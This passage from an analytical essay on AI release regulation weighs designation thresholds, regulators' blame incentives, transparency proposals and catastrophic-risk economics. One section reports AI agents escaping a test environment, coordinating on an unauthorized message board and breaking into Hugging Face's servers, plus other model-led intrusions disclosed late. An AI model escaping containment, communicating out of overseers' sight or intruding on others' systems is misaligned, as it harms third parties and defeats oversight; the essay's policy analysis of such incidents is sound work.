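To see why lighter duties justify more designations, suppose a dangerous model would cause 90 units of harm, as in the earlier examples, and that these duties would prevent half of it. Suppose also that complying with them costs 0.5 units, whether or not the model is dangerous. Designation is then worthwhile when

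0.5 × 90 × *p* > 0.5,

or when the probability of danger *p* is above about 1.1%. Refusing a release altogether makes sense only above 10%, because the public then loses the whole benefit. If the Commission designated a hundred models that each had a 2% chance of being dangerous, about 98 of them would turn out to be harmless. The designations would cost 50 units and prevent about 90, so they would still be worth it.

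If the duties cost 2 units per model, the same hundred designations would cost 200 units and prevent the same 90 units of harm. Small companies could well face costs that high, because they have fewer staff to do the paperwork. A critic who wants to show that the EU designates too many models therefore needs to measure what compliance costs and how much harm it prevents, not just count the harmless models on the list.

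### Developers that designate their own models

AI developers have also applied their own danger labels to models without proof that the danger was real. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, although it hadn't established that the model had crossed the company's threshold for those safeguards. Two months later, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology while saying that it lacked definitive evidence. Testers can rarely prove that a model is unable to do something, so an official who used the "cannot rule out" standard would designate almost every leading model. No regulator made either company use it, which suggests that caution about uncertain dangers doesn't come only from officials' fear of blame. The companies may have been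 protecting their reputations or preparing for lawsuits, and calling a model dangerous also advertises its power. But both companies still released their models, with filters that blocked some requests. Such a strict standard was practical for them because the label was far less of a burden than holding the model back would have been.

### Blame after the intrusions

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Agents are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. According to the complaint by Protect Democracy, an outside investigation found that roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated on a message board they weren't supposed to have, and that some 700 took part in the attack. Anthropic then confirmed that its models had broken into other organizations three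 times. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that companies disclosed more such cases, often weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers discovered them.

The critics' argument assumes that officials get the blame when a product they allowed does harm. If that were already true of AI, one would expect some of the anger about these intrusions to fall on the people who had been reviewing the companies' models.

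Most of the scrutiny fell on the companies. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Egyptian newspaper's account of a Bloomberg report, says the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, laid the groundwork for legal action against AI companies over the safety of their products. In October, a White House task force on AI warned developers that they would face unspecified consequences if they didn't report and fix security incidents. Outside investigators from the research groups METR and Redwood Research studied how the agents in the Hugging Face attack had behaved and worked together. None of these inquiries was meant to establish what government testers had known or missed.

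Politicians criticized the government, but not its testers. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* quotes Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, who accused Trump of "completely failing to keep us safe from the dangers of AI." He was blaming the president for doing too little in general, and any opposition politician might have said the same. Protect Democracy sued officials over their secrecy, but didn't claim that they had cleared a dangerous model.

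This is only a weak test of the blame argument, because the Hugging Face attack happened inside OpenAI's own testing. No official had allowed the agents onto the market, so there was no wrongful release to blame anyone for. A review before release might have revealed that the agents were inclined to break out, but an official who examines a finished model shortly before its release can't prevent an attack during its development. TNW, a technology site, is therefore only partly right to describe such incidents as exactly what a review before release is supposed to address.

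Mythos 5 comes closer. A month after the government lifted its controls on the model, Anthropic named it among those involved in its three break-ins. Officials had examined Mythos 5 more closely than almost any other model and had approved its return, but critics don't seem to have blamed them. The officials would have had a reasonable defense if Anthropic hadn't discovered the break-ins by then, but they don't appear to have needed it.

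So the first half of the blame argument hasn't held for AI, at least while review is voluntary and secret. The blame that the people who test models can expect per unit of harm, *a* in the formula for the release threshold, has been close to zero. This could change quickly if Congress made approval compulsory, because after an attack reporters would ask who had signed the approval, as they do with drugs.

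The intrusions put pressure on the officials' superiors. According to CNA, the administration faces mounting demands to deal with agents that hack without permission, and Trump set up the task force amid this concern. A president who is worried about embarrassment can tell the NSA to be stricter, even if the public has never heard of the people who run its tests. This pressure differs somewhat from the kind critics describe at the FDA, because it doesn't depend on tracing a particular mistake to a particular official. It is also probably less steady, since it rises after an incident and fades as news coverage declines.

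### Pressure to be lenient

Strong opposing pressure weakened the executive order before Trump signed it. An early draft would have made the review mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Trump then postponed a signing planned for May 21. Biometric Update's *Trump’s frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered* reports that he didn't want to do anything that could hinder America's lead over China. By June, before anybody had tested a model under the order, the review had become voluntary and had been cut from 90 days to 30. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* describes the shorter period as a compromise between the administration's security officials and its opponents of regulation.

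Concern about China isn't necessarily a bias. If a delay would let a rival country overtake the United States, a fair official would count that loss in *B*, the benefit of release. But a short review delays the sale of a model much more than the research behind it. Giving the NSA the model a month before the public may even help the government compete with China in hacking. Concern about China is a stronger argument against the rule restricting employees, which could slow the research itself.

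Some industry pressure has favored government testing. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that David Sacks and other White House advisers warned that overzealous testing could slow deployment. At the same time, OpenAI was defending CAISI, the government's civilian testing center, against officials who wanted to reduce its role, so it was not simply trying to avoid review. A company might want competent testers because their approval reassures customers. It might also prefer testers it has worked with for years to an intelligence agency it can't predict.

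The security officials won part of that fight when National Cyber Director Cairncross and others told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they carried out the executive order. This gave more influence to people who care about security, which should favor caution. But it also removed the reports that would have let outsiders notice if the government had underestimated a model, which made leniency safer for the officials concerned. Decisions could therefore become either more cautious or more lenient.

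The government's dependence on developers may be the most lasting reason for leniency. Officials need developers to hand over models voluntarily, explain how they work and admit when something has gone wrong. On November 12, only a month after threatening developers with consequences, the task force urged agencies to limit companies' legal liability for cyber incidents for the next 12 months, so that companies would report more of them. The change is understandable, because companies that expect punishment will hide what they can, and the late disclosures after July suggest that they were able to hide a lot. But a government that softens penalties to get information will also find it awkward to designate a model against its developer's wishes.

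Developers also depend on the government. They sell to it, they want to avoid another order like the one against Fable 5, and some have already displeased it. The Defense Department labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which keeps military contractors from using its products. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute and Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, share Castro's worry that officials could use their influence over releases to punish a developer. A government with this influence could be too lenient with its friends and too strict with its critics, so its average strictness might look reasonable even if most of its individual decisions were wrong.

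### Proposals for decisions that outsiders can check

De Mooy accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable and suggests ways to make the decisions easier to check. The government would publish which abilities lead to a designation and what standard of evidence it uses. It would finish each review by a deadline, after which the developer could release the model. It would also give written reasons, allow developers to appeal, and publish the number, length and outcomes of its reviews each year. The Federation of American Scientists also proposes using independent assessors. Some of these measures would reveal only one kind of error.

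| Proposal | Would it expose needless restrictions? | Would it expose wrongful releases? |
|---|---|---|
| Published thresholds | Yes, if the model clearly falls below them | Yes, if outsiders test the model after its release |
| Written reasons for restrictions only | Yes | No |
| Written reasons for every decision | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline with automatic release | Only those caused by slow reviews | No, and it could cause some |
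| Appeals by developers | Yes | No |
| Yearly figures | No, but they would show how often officials restrict models | No, but they would show how often officials clear them |
| Independent retests of both restricted and cleared models | Yes | Yes |

Officials can fairly object to publishing everything about their thresholds, because criminals could learn which attacks the government can't detect, and developers could train their models to score just below the line. De Mooy answers that export controls on encryption and computer chips have long used public limits while the government kept its methods secret. Something similar should work for AI. Officials could publish, for example, that a model qualifies if it can break into a well-defended company network without human help, but keep the particular networks and attacks secret. Developers would then know roughly what to expect.

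Requiring officials to give written reasons for clearances as well as restrictions, as De Mooy proposes, would have the most balanced effect. Developers will ask why officials restricted a model, but nobody is likely to ask why they cleared one until something goes wrong. By then, the people involved may have left or may remember their reasons too favorably. A record made at the time would let investigators tell whether an official ignored clear evidence or made a sensible decision that turned out badly. This could protect careful officials from being blamed in hindsight.

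Deadlines make slow reviews visible, but the FDA's experience suggests that officials in a hurry may let through more unsafe products. The bigger problem, as with the American AI Security Act, is that an official could release a model by letting the deadline pass. De Mooy would let the government continue a restriction if it stated its legal authority and the basis for the restriction. This helps in the clearest cases, but an uncertain official would still find it easier to do nothing. Requiring her to sign a decision by the deadline would remove that option.

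Appeals would help only the developers of restricted models. Nobody appeals against a clearance, because the people whom the model will harm don't know it yet. If Congress created only an appeal, officials would face a second review when they were strict but not when they were lenient, which would give them a reason to be lenient. An appeal could still be worthwhile, since a developer that faces a mistaken or vindictive designation has no other remedy, but somebody should also examine the clearances. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, criticizes the order for giving no role to the GAO, which once documented the FDA's delays for Congress. The GAO would be a natural choice, because its investigators could read secret files and report the overall results without revealing the tests.

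The Federation of American Scientists suggests that research centers such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory act as outside assessors. These centers already have secure buildings, cleared staff and experience with the agencies involved. This would meet an objection from Representative Gottheimer, who thinks that outside testing organizations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. The federation argues that the centers have no stake in the result, because developers don't pay them. But the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the centers and already pays for much of their work. They would therefore be better placed to resist pressure from developers than to tell the NSA's director that he had made a mistake.

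Any retest should include many of the models that officials cleared. If one in ten cleared models were dangerous, a random sample of five would contain no dangerous models about 59% of the time, and a sample of 20 would contain none about 12% of the time. There are so few leading models that assessors could probably retest nearly all of them.

Temporary restrictions also produce evidence that a permanent refusal would not. Once a restricted model goes on general sale, as GPT-5.6 did after two weeks, outsiders can test it and investigators can look for attacks that used it. If it is no better at hacking than older models, the restriction was probably unnecessary. A lack of attacks is harder to interpret, because the trusted partners may have fixed the weaknesses in time. The government could partly resolve this by publishing how many weaknesses the partners fixed during each restriction, which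 would reveal very little about its tests.

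## Whether catastrophic risk reverses the argument

In most of the examples so far, a dangerous AI model does 90 units of harm, nine times the benefit of a safe one. Supporters of strict review often fear something much worse, such as an engineered pandemic or AI systems that people can no longer control. They argue that the case against overcautious drug regulators doesn't apply to a product that could do that much harm.

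Their argument requires both that a possible catastrophe justifies more caution and that officials would be cautious enough. The first claim follows almost directly from the formula for the release threshold. But it doesn't imply the second, because an official who responds to blame becomes more cautious only if the blame she expects grows with the harm.

### A limit on blame

A *catastrophic tail* is a set of very unlikely outcomes so harmful that they account for most of the expected loss. Suppose that a dangerous AI model usually causes 90 units of harm but has a 1% chance of causing 100,000. Its average harm *H* is then about 1,089, and more than 90% of that comes from the unlikely outcome. If the benefit *B* is still 10, society's release threshold falls from 10% to about 0.9%.

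The official's threshold may not fall with it. She can lose her job and her reputation only once, so a disaster a hundred times as bad doesn't bring her a hundred times the blame. She may have left office before the harm appears, and after a large enough catastrophe there might be nobody left to hold a hearing. Let *K* be the largest harm for which the public can blame her. She then releases an AI model only when

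*p* < *bB* / (*bB* + *a* × min(*H*, *K*)),

where min(*H*, *K*) is the smaller of the two. Suppose that *K* is 90, and that *a* and *b* are 1 and 0.2, as before.

| Harm if dangerous (*H*) | Society's threshold | Official's threshold | The official is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10% | 2.2% | Too cautious |
| 450 | 2.2% | 2.2% | Right |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 2.2% | Too lenient |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 2.2% | Far too lenient |

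The two thresholds cross at *H* = *aK*/*b*, which is 450 here. At that point, the official counts only a fifth of the harm and a fifth of the lost benefit, so her two mistakes cancel out. Below 450 she is too cautious, as the FDA's critics say, and above it she is too lenient.

Suppose the regulator has to decide whether to release a hundred AI models, each with a 1% chance of causing 10,000 units of harm. She expects 0.9 units of blame for each release and about 2 for each refusal, so she releases them all. On average, 99 are safe and together bring 990 units of benefit, while one causes 10,000 units of harm.

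This is only an illustration, because nobody has measured *K* or the other values, and changing them can move the crossover a long way. If *K* were ten times higher, the crossover would be at 4,500, and the official would be too cautious about a much wider range of dangers. If she expected less blame for a unit of harm than for a unit of lost benefit, there would be no crossover, and she would be too lenient whatever the size of the harm. The people who now test AI models for the government may have that expectation.

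The critics' remedy also has a drawback if blame has a limit. They want officials to face as much blame for lost benefits as for equal harm, which means raising *b* to 1. That would correct the official's decisions about ordinary models, where *H* is 90, but it would also raise her threshold for catastrophic ones to 10%. At an *H* of 10,000, her threshold would rise from about 22 times society's to 100 times.

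The limit matters much less if the official also cares about the public. If she weighs each unit of public gain or loss the same as a unit of blame, her threshold at an *H* of 10,000 is about 0.12%, compared with society's 0.10%. The crossover is still at 450, but the remaining error is small. Whether officials would be careful enough about a catastrophe therefore depends heavily on how much they are willing to risk for a benefit that earns them no credit.

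### Whether anyone rewards prevention

Wiener (2016), in *The tragedy of the uncommons*, gives reasons to doubt that the public would push officials in the right direction. The title plays on the "tragedy of the commons," in which people ruin a shared resource, such as a fishery, because each gains by taking more. Communities can escape that tragedy by learning from experience and agreeing on limits, according to CSER's summary of a lecture by Wiener, also titled *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*. People have no such experience to learn from when a catastrophe has never happened.

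Wiener attributes the neglect of these risks to several causes. People judge a danger by the examples they can recall, and they can recall none for these risks. Their concern also doesn't rise in proportion to the number of victims, and no legal penalty can match the harm. The last two causes work much like the limit *K*. Wiener also observes that experts worry more than the public about rare catastrophes, while the reverse is usually true of familiar dangers. An official who followed public concern would then be too strict about familiar dangers and too lax about rare catastrophes.

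Some evidence for this comes from American elections. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared federal spending on natural disasters with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, county by county. They distinguished relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood barriers.

Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending, giving it about 0.77 percentage points more of the vote where that spending rose from $1 to $10 per person. Spending on preparedness had no detectable effect on the vote, even when a project started and finished within one presidential term and the president could have taken credit for it. The amount of damage in a county had no significant effect either, which suggests that voters hardly punished presidents for failing to prevent it.

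Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $7 of damage within a single election cycle and about $15 in total. In an average year, the federal government spent $3.05 billion on relief and only $195 million on preparedness. Spending another dollar per person on preparedness would have cost about $291 million and left the public some $4 billion better off. The $4 billion figure is probably too high, because it assumes that the extra projects would have been as useful as the ones the government had already chosen.

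Floods and hurricanes recur, so voters have many chances to learn what protection is worth. If they still don't reward it, they seem unlikely to reward an official for averting a kind of disaster that nobody has seen. But voters may overlook prevention because its benefits are shared. They also ignored relief that paid for shared needs such as clearing debris, and rewarded only money that went to individuals. Refusing a dangerous AI model would likewise benefit many people who can't tell that they gained anything, so an official should expect little credit under either explanation.

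Prevention can become popular after a shock. After the September 11 attacks, the government invested heavily in airport security, and Healy and Malhotra suggest that it perhaps invested too much. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, 64% of California voters approved a $4.1 billion plan for flood control in their own state. But the concern may not last. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairing levees and pumps as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters called flood protection their top concern, though the two surveys asked somewhat different questions.

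Surveys are more hopeful than the election results. 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarizes a 2022 study which, according to its title, claims that legislators fail to use voters' support for preparedness. WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021) describes research which found that people opposed preparedness spending because they were uninformed or misinformed about its benefits, not because they lacked experience with disasters. Both findings could be consistent with the voting data, since people may value protection when asked about it but forget it when they vote. An official who wants to keep her job will respond to what people do about her decisions, not what they say in surveys. Still, if lack of information is the main obstacle, publishing estimates of averted harm might earn officials some credit for preventing it.

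### How much weight a tail deserves

Even an official who ignored blame would have to decide how much weight to give a very unlikely disaster. In 2009 work on climate change, the economist Martin Weitzman argued that such disasters could outweigh everything else in a cost-benefit analysis.

The answer depends on how fast the probability falls as the harm grows. Suppose there is a 1% chance of 100 units of harm, which adds 1 unit to the expected loss. If each doubling of the harm cuts its probability to a tenth, then a harm of 200 adds 0.2 units, a harm of 400 adds 0.04, and the total never exceeds 1.25. But if each doubling only halves the probability, every doubling adds another unit, and the total grows without limit. The tail is then "fat," and the worst outcomes add as much to the expected loss as the more likely ones.

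Weitzman thought our uncertainty about the climate had a fat tail, because there is too little data to rule out extreme warming. He also made the common economic assumption that a loss hurts people more the closer they are to having nothing. Together, these assumptions imply that the expected loss is infinite and that society should give up almost anything to reduce the danger, a result known as the dismal theorem.

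William Nordhaus, another economist who studies climate change, replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and the analysis treats the near-extinction of humanity as infinitely bad. People don't behave as if it were, since they accept small risks of death for modest gains, and no country spends its whole income on watching for asteroids. The theorem also assumes that society can't see a disaster coming and change course in time.

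Nordhaus seems right that an infinite loss can't guide policy, because it would justify almost any sacrifice to reduce almost any risk. Weitzman recognized that putting a finite value on survival makes the answer finite, though it then depends heavily on that value. But the case for more caution doesn't depend on an infinite loss. In the doubling example, if the harm can't exceed about 100,000, the expected loss is 11 units, compared with 1 unit from the smallest disaster alone. The blame an official expects would rise only from 0.9 to 1.8, because she counts none of those disasters as worse than 90.

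AI may differ most from climate change on the assumption about learning. The climate changes over decades, so governments have time to react to bad news, but they might have only weeks if an AI model helped somebody release a virus.

### How fast to adopt a dangerous technology

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, work out how quickly an economy should adopt a technology such as AI when nobody yet knows whether it has disastrous uses. If a disaster happens, industries that use the technology try to go back to the old one, but some can't. Every year without a disaster makes it less likely that there will ever be one.

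In their numerical example, the initial chance that AI has such uses is 20%, and if so, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 quiet years, the chance that a disaster is still coming has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. An industry should switch to AI when

extra output today > chance of disaster now × chance of being unable to switch back × loss if it can't.

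Industries where misuse would do the least damage should therefore adopt AI first. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the damage would be between one and five times an industry's output, and that half the industries using AI couldn't switch back. Full adoption should take about 40 years if AI adds 0.6 percentage points to yearly growth, and almost 60 if it adds 1.8 points.

By their formula, a technology that grows faster should spread more slowly. After 40 years, about 78% of industries should have adopted the slower-growing technology, but only about 30% the faster-growing one. Part of the reason is that a more capable technology does more damage when misused. A delay also matters less when the gains will keep growing for a long time. The result holds only if the damage would exceed the output AI produces. If the damage is small, faster growth is a reason for faster adoption.

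Acemoglu and Lensman warn that these conclusions depend on their assumptions, including that society learns about the danger at the same rate whether or not it uses AI. This makes waiting unusually informative. If people learned mainly from use, a society that held back would learn little, and some early adoption would be worth the risk as an experiment. The 20% is simply double the median estimate of extinction risk in a survey of AI experts, so the 40 and 60 years are not forecasts.

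In their model, companies adopt AI too quickly because they bear only part of the damage it might cause. One remedy would be to temporarily ban AI in the industries where it could do the most harm and let other industries choose whether to use it. That would give up fewer of AI's benefits than holding back a whole AI model, but it works only if the government can control who uses the model and for what. A rule about which industries may use AI will not stop criminals who want to attack a hospital.

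Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considers the worst case, in which AI might kill everyone. In his simplest model, AI raises people's consumption by 10% a year but also brings some risk of extinction each year. Society should keep using it as long as

yearly risk × value of a year of life < yearly growth,

where the value of a year of life is measured in years of consumption. For Americans this value is about 6, since they consume around $40,000 a year each and value a year of life at about $250,000. If the yearly risk is 2%, the left side is 12%, and society should stop at once. If the risk is 1%, the left side is only 6%, and society should continue. But as people get richer, their lives become more valuable to them, and society should stop when the value of a year reaches 10.

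How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal, which economists measure with a number called γ. If γ is 1, a year of life doesn't reach a value of 10 until consumption has grown 55-fold, which takes 40 years and brings a total extinction risk of about one in three. If γ is 2, consumption has to grow by only 57%, which takes four and a half years and brings a total risk of about 4%. Jones says he made up the yearly risks, so these results are useful mainly for showing how much depends on the assumptions.

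In a second version, society accepts or refuses AI once, and all the danger comes at that moment. Jones calculates the highest chance of extinction that would be worth accepting to get growth of 10% a year instead of 2%.

| How fast extra consumption loses its appeal (γ) | Highest acceptable risk if lifespans stay the same | Highest acceptable risk if AI halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% |
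| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Greater wealth does little to justify the gamble when γ is 2 or more. At γ = 2, even infinite consumption would raise the acceptable risk only from 4.9% to 7.1%, because there is a limit to how much a person can gain from consuming more. Longer lives make a far bigger difference, since they are the same kind of benefit as avoiding extinction. This extends the invisible graveyard argument to everyone whom AI-designed medicines might have saved.

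Jones's figures are for a choice about AI as a whole, so they don't apply directly to one model. An acceptable risk of 4.9% means losing everything is about 19 times as bad as losing the benefits of AI. If a particular model accounts for 1% of those benefits, the acceptable risk from releasing it is only about 0.05%. Similarly, delaying one model for a month might slightly delay some medical research, but it wouldn't stop the death rate from eventually halving.

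The figures also vary greatly with how much weight people give the future. If future generations count almost as much as the present one, the acceptable risk falls toward zero when AI brings only wealth. When AI also lengthens lives, the acceptable risk can go above 90%, since all those generations would live longer too. Jones adds that his method treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, although many people think extinction is worse. This supports caution with a technology that might kill everyone, but adopting any of these percentages as a rule would be a mistake.

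### Mistakes that end the experiment

Viscusi and Zeckhauser's case for trying an uncertain product depends on being able to stop using it. In their example of a patient who needs treatment twice, the new treatment came out ahead, by 1.08 to 1, only because the patient could switch back after a failure. Suppose instead that a failure of the new treatment also ruins the second round, while a failure of the old one does not. The new treatment's expected total is then

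0.5 × (1 + 2/3) + 0.5 × (0 + 0) ≈ 0.83.

The doctors still learn as much from a failure, but the patient can no longer use what they learn, so a gain of 8% becomes a loss of 17%.

A run of successes isn't very reassuring either. If one release in a thousand led to catastrophe, there would still be a 95% chance that the first 50 releases all went well. Wiener concludes that this inability to learn from experience, rather than uncertainty itself, is the best argument for acting in advance. That seems right, because uncertainty about a reversible danger is often a good reason to run a trial.

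Much of the harm from AI is reversible, or at least small enough to learn from. A hospital can restore its computers after an attack, though patients may suffer in the meantime. Developers learned a lot about how AI agents behave from the intrusions of July 2026, which were not catastrophes. If smaller accidents of the same kind usually come before a catastrophe, a regulator can allow AI models to be released and tighten the rules as problems appear. If the first serious accident could be the catastrophe, she has to rely on testing before release.

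Giving a model to a few trusted organizations first is a reasonable compromise, since the developer can still withdraw it. But a limited release mostly shows how the model helps defenders and can't show how inventively criminals will use it.

### Probabilities that nobody can check

Critics can reply that an official could use this reasoning to refuse anything. If *H* is 10,000, the threshold is 0.1%, and if *H* is 10 million, it is one in a million. No test can show that a model is that safe. To show from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one model in a thousand is dangerous, researchers would need about 3,000 comparable models that had all proved safe. Carpenter and Ezell warn against choosing the strictest rule whenever somebody can imagine the end of the world, and their warning applies here.

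An official can partly answer this objection by describing a particular route to catastrophe and estimating the probability of each step. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a terrorist group would try to use a model to make a virus, a 10% chance that the model would then give the group help it couldn't find elsewhere, and a 10% chance that the group would then overcome the practical difficulties. The probability of all three is 0.1%. Each estimate may be wrong, but outsiders can dispute them separately, and testers can study the second one directly. If older models already give the same help, the new one adds little danger, however terrible the virus would be.

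Rough estimates are also enough for many decisions. If society's threshold is 1%, expert estimates ranging from 2% to 20% all imply refusal, and estimates ranging from 0.01% to 0.5% all imply release. The official needs a more exact figure only when the estimates fall on both sides of the threshold.

Society should also limit what it will sacrifice to prevent catastrophes. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley conclude that democratic governments can't set policy using an argument that gives great weight to the interests of people who might live in the far future. That argument implies that governments should reduce the risk of extinction even if people alive today must make extreme sacrifices. Shulman and Thornley argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more than governments do on preventing catastrophes. The same analysis can reject a precaution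 that costs too much. *Addressing Catastrophic Risks* gives the example of banning deepwater drilling, which would remove one source of disasters but would often be a bad idea.

These replies don't fully answer the critics. An official who wants to refuse a model can still choose pessimistic estimates that nobody can prove wrong, but one who wants to release it can choose optimistic ones just as easily. The lack of reliable probabilities is a good reason to make both officials write down their estimates, but not to treat the danger as zero.

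### Catastrophes that restriction could cause

Blocking a model can also be catastrophic if the model would have prevented a disaster. Claude Mythos Preview, the hacking model that Anthropic withheld from the public, shows what defenders could lose. According to R&D World (2026), Mozilla used it to fix 271 security flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found. Cloudflare, which protects websites from attacks, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Across about 50 organizations, the model found more than 10,000 serious flaws that the software's makers hadn't known about. If no one had been allowed to use the model and criminals had found enough of these flaws first, the damage could have been enormous.

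The release threshold can include this possibility. Let *C* be the harm of some other catastrophe, and let *q* be the amount by which releasing the model lowers its probability. Release is then worthwhile when

*p* < (*B* + *qC*) / (*B* + *H*).

If *H* and *C* are both 10,000 and *q* is 0.1%, society's threshold doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%. If *q* is 1%, it rises to 1.1%. Nobody would blame the official for an attack that a delayed model would have prevented, so her own threshold stays at 2.2%. If release lowers the chance of the other catastrophe by more than about two percentage points, she is again too cautious, so the critics' original conclusion can still hold in principle.

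The Mythos case supports a narrower conclusion, because Mozilla, Cloudflare and the others found those flaws while the public had no access to the model. Restricting the model to defenders kept this benefit, which a complete refusal would have lost. The number of flaws the companies found also doesn't measure how many attacks they prevented, because criminals might never have found most of the flaws, and a flaw can be found without being fixed.

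Restricted access does leave out organizations that aren't chosen. A small water company can install the fixes that a large software maker sends it, but it can't search its own unusual equipment for flaws. Some defensive tools might never be built. Gans (2024) cites research finding that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of companies' legal liability. If unclear rules discourage developers of defensive AI in the same way, the loss would be very hard to see.

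Wiener also warns that careless precautions against one catastrophe can increase the risk of another. Officials should therefore ask for the same evidence about both. Someone who says a model will prevent an attack on the power grid should explain who will use the model, which weaknesses they could repair and why existing models aren't good enough. The value of *q* is no easier to check than that of *p*, and developers have an obvious reason to exaggerate it.

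### Most designations are about something smaller

Critics can also accept the whole argument about catastrophes and point out that few designations involve one. The known American restrictions mostly concerned hacking, and the European threshold covers many outdated models. A serious cyberattack could be catastrophic, but most hacking isn't, so judging every capable model by the worst case would be the overcaution that the critics describe.

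Suppose that 99 out of every hundred dangerous models would each cause 90 units of harm, and the remaining one would cause 10,000. If the official can't tell them apart, the average harm is about 189 units, and society's threshold is about 5%. The official's threshold is still 2.2%, so she is too cautious overall, even though the rare model accounts for more than half of the expected harm.

If testers can tell the two kinds of model apart, society should refuse an ordinary model when its chance of being dangerous exceeds 10%, and a potentially catastrophic one when that chance exceeds 0.1%. An official whose blame is capped at 90 would use a threshold of 2.2% for both. She would wrongly refuse an ordinary model with a 5% chance of being dangerous and wrongly release a potentially catastrophic one with a 1% chance. Making her more or less cautious across the board could correct only one of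 these mistakes.

Separate rules could correct both, with light duties for models with ordinary hacking ability and a much stricter standard for models that testers think could help cause mass deaths. This would work only if tests can reliably distinguish the two kinds. Officials would also need a reason not to move doubtful cases into the stricter group, such as having to explain in writing how the model could cause a catastrophe.
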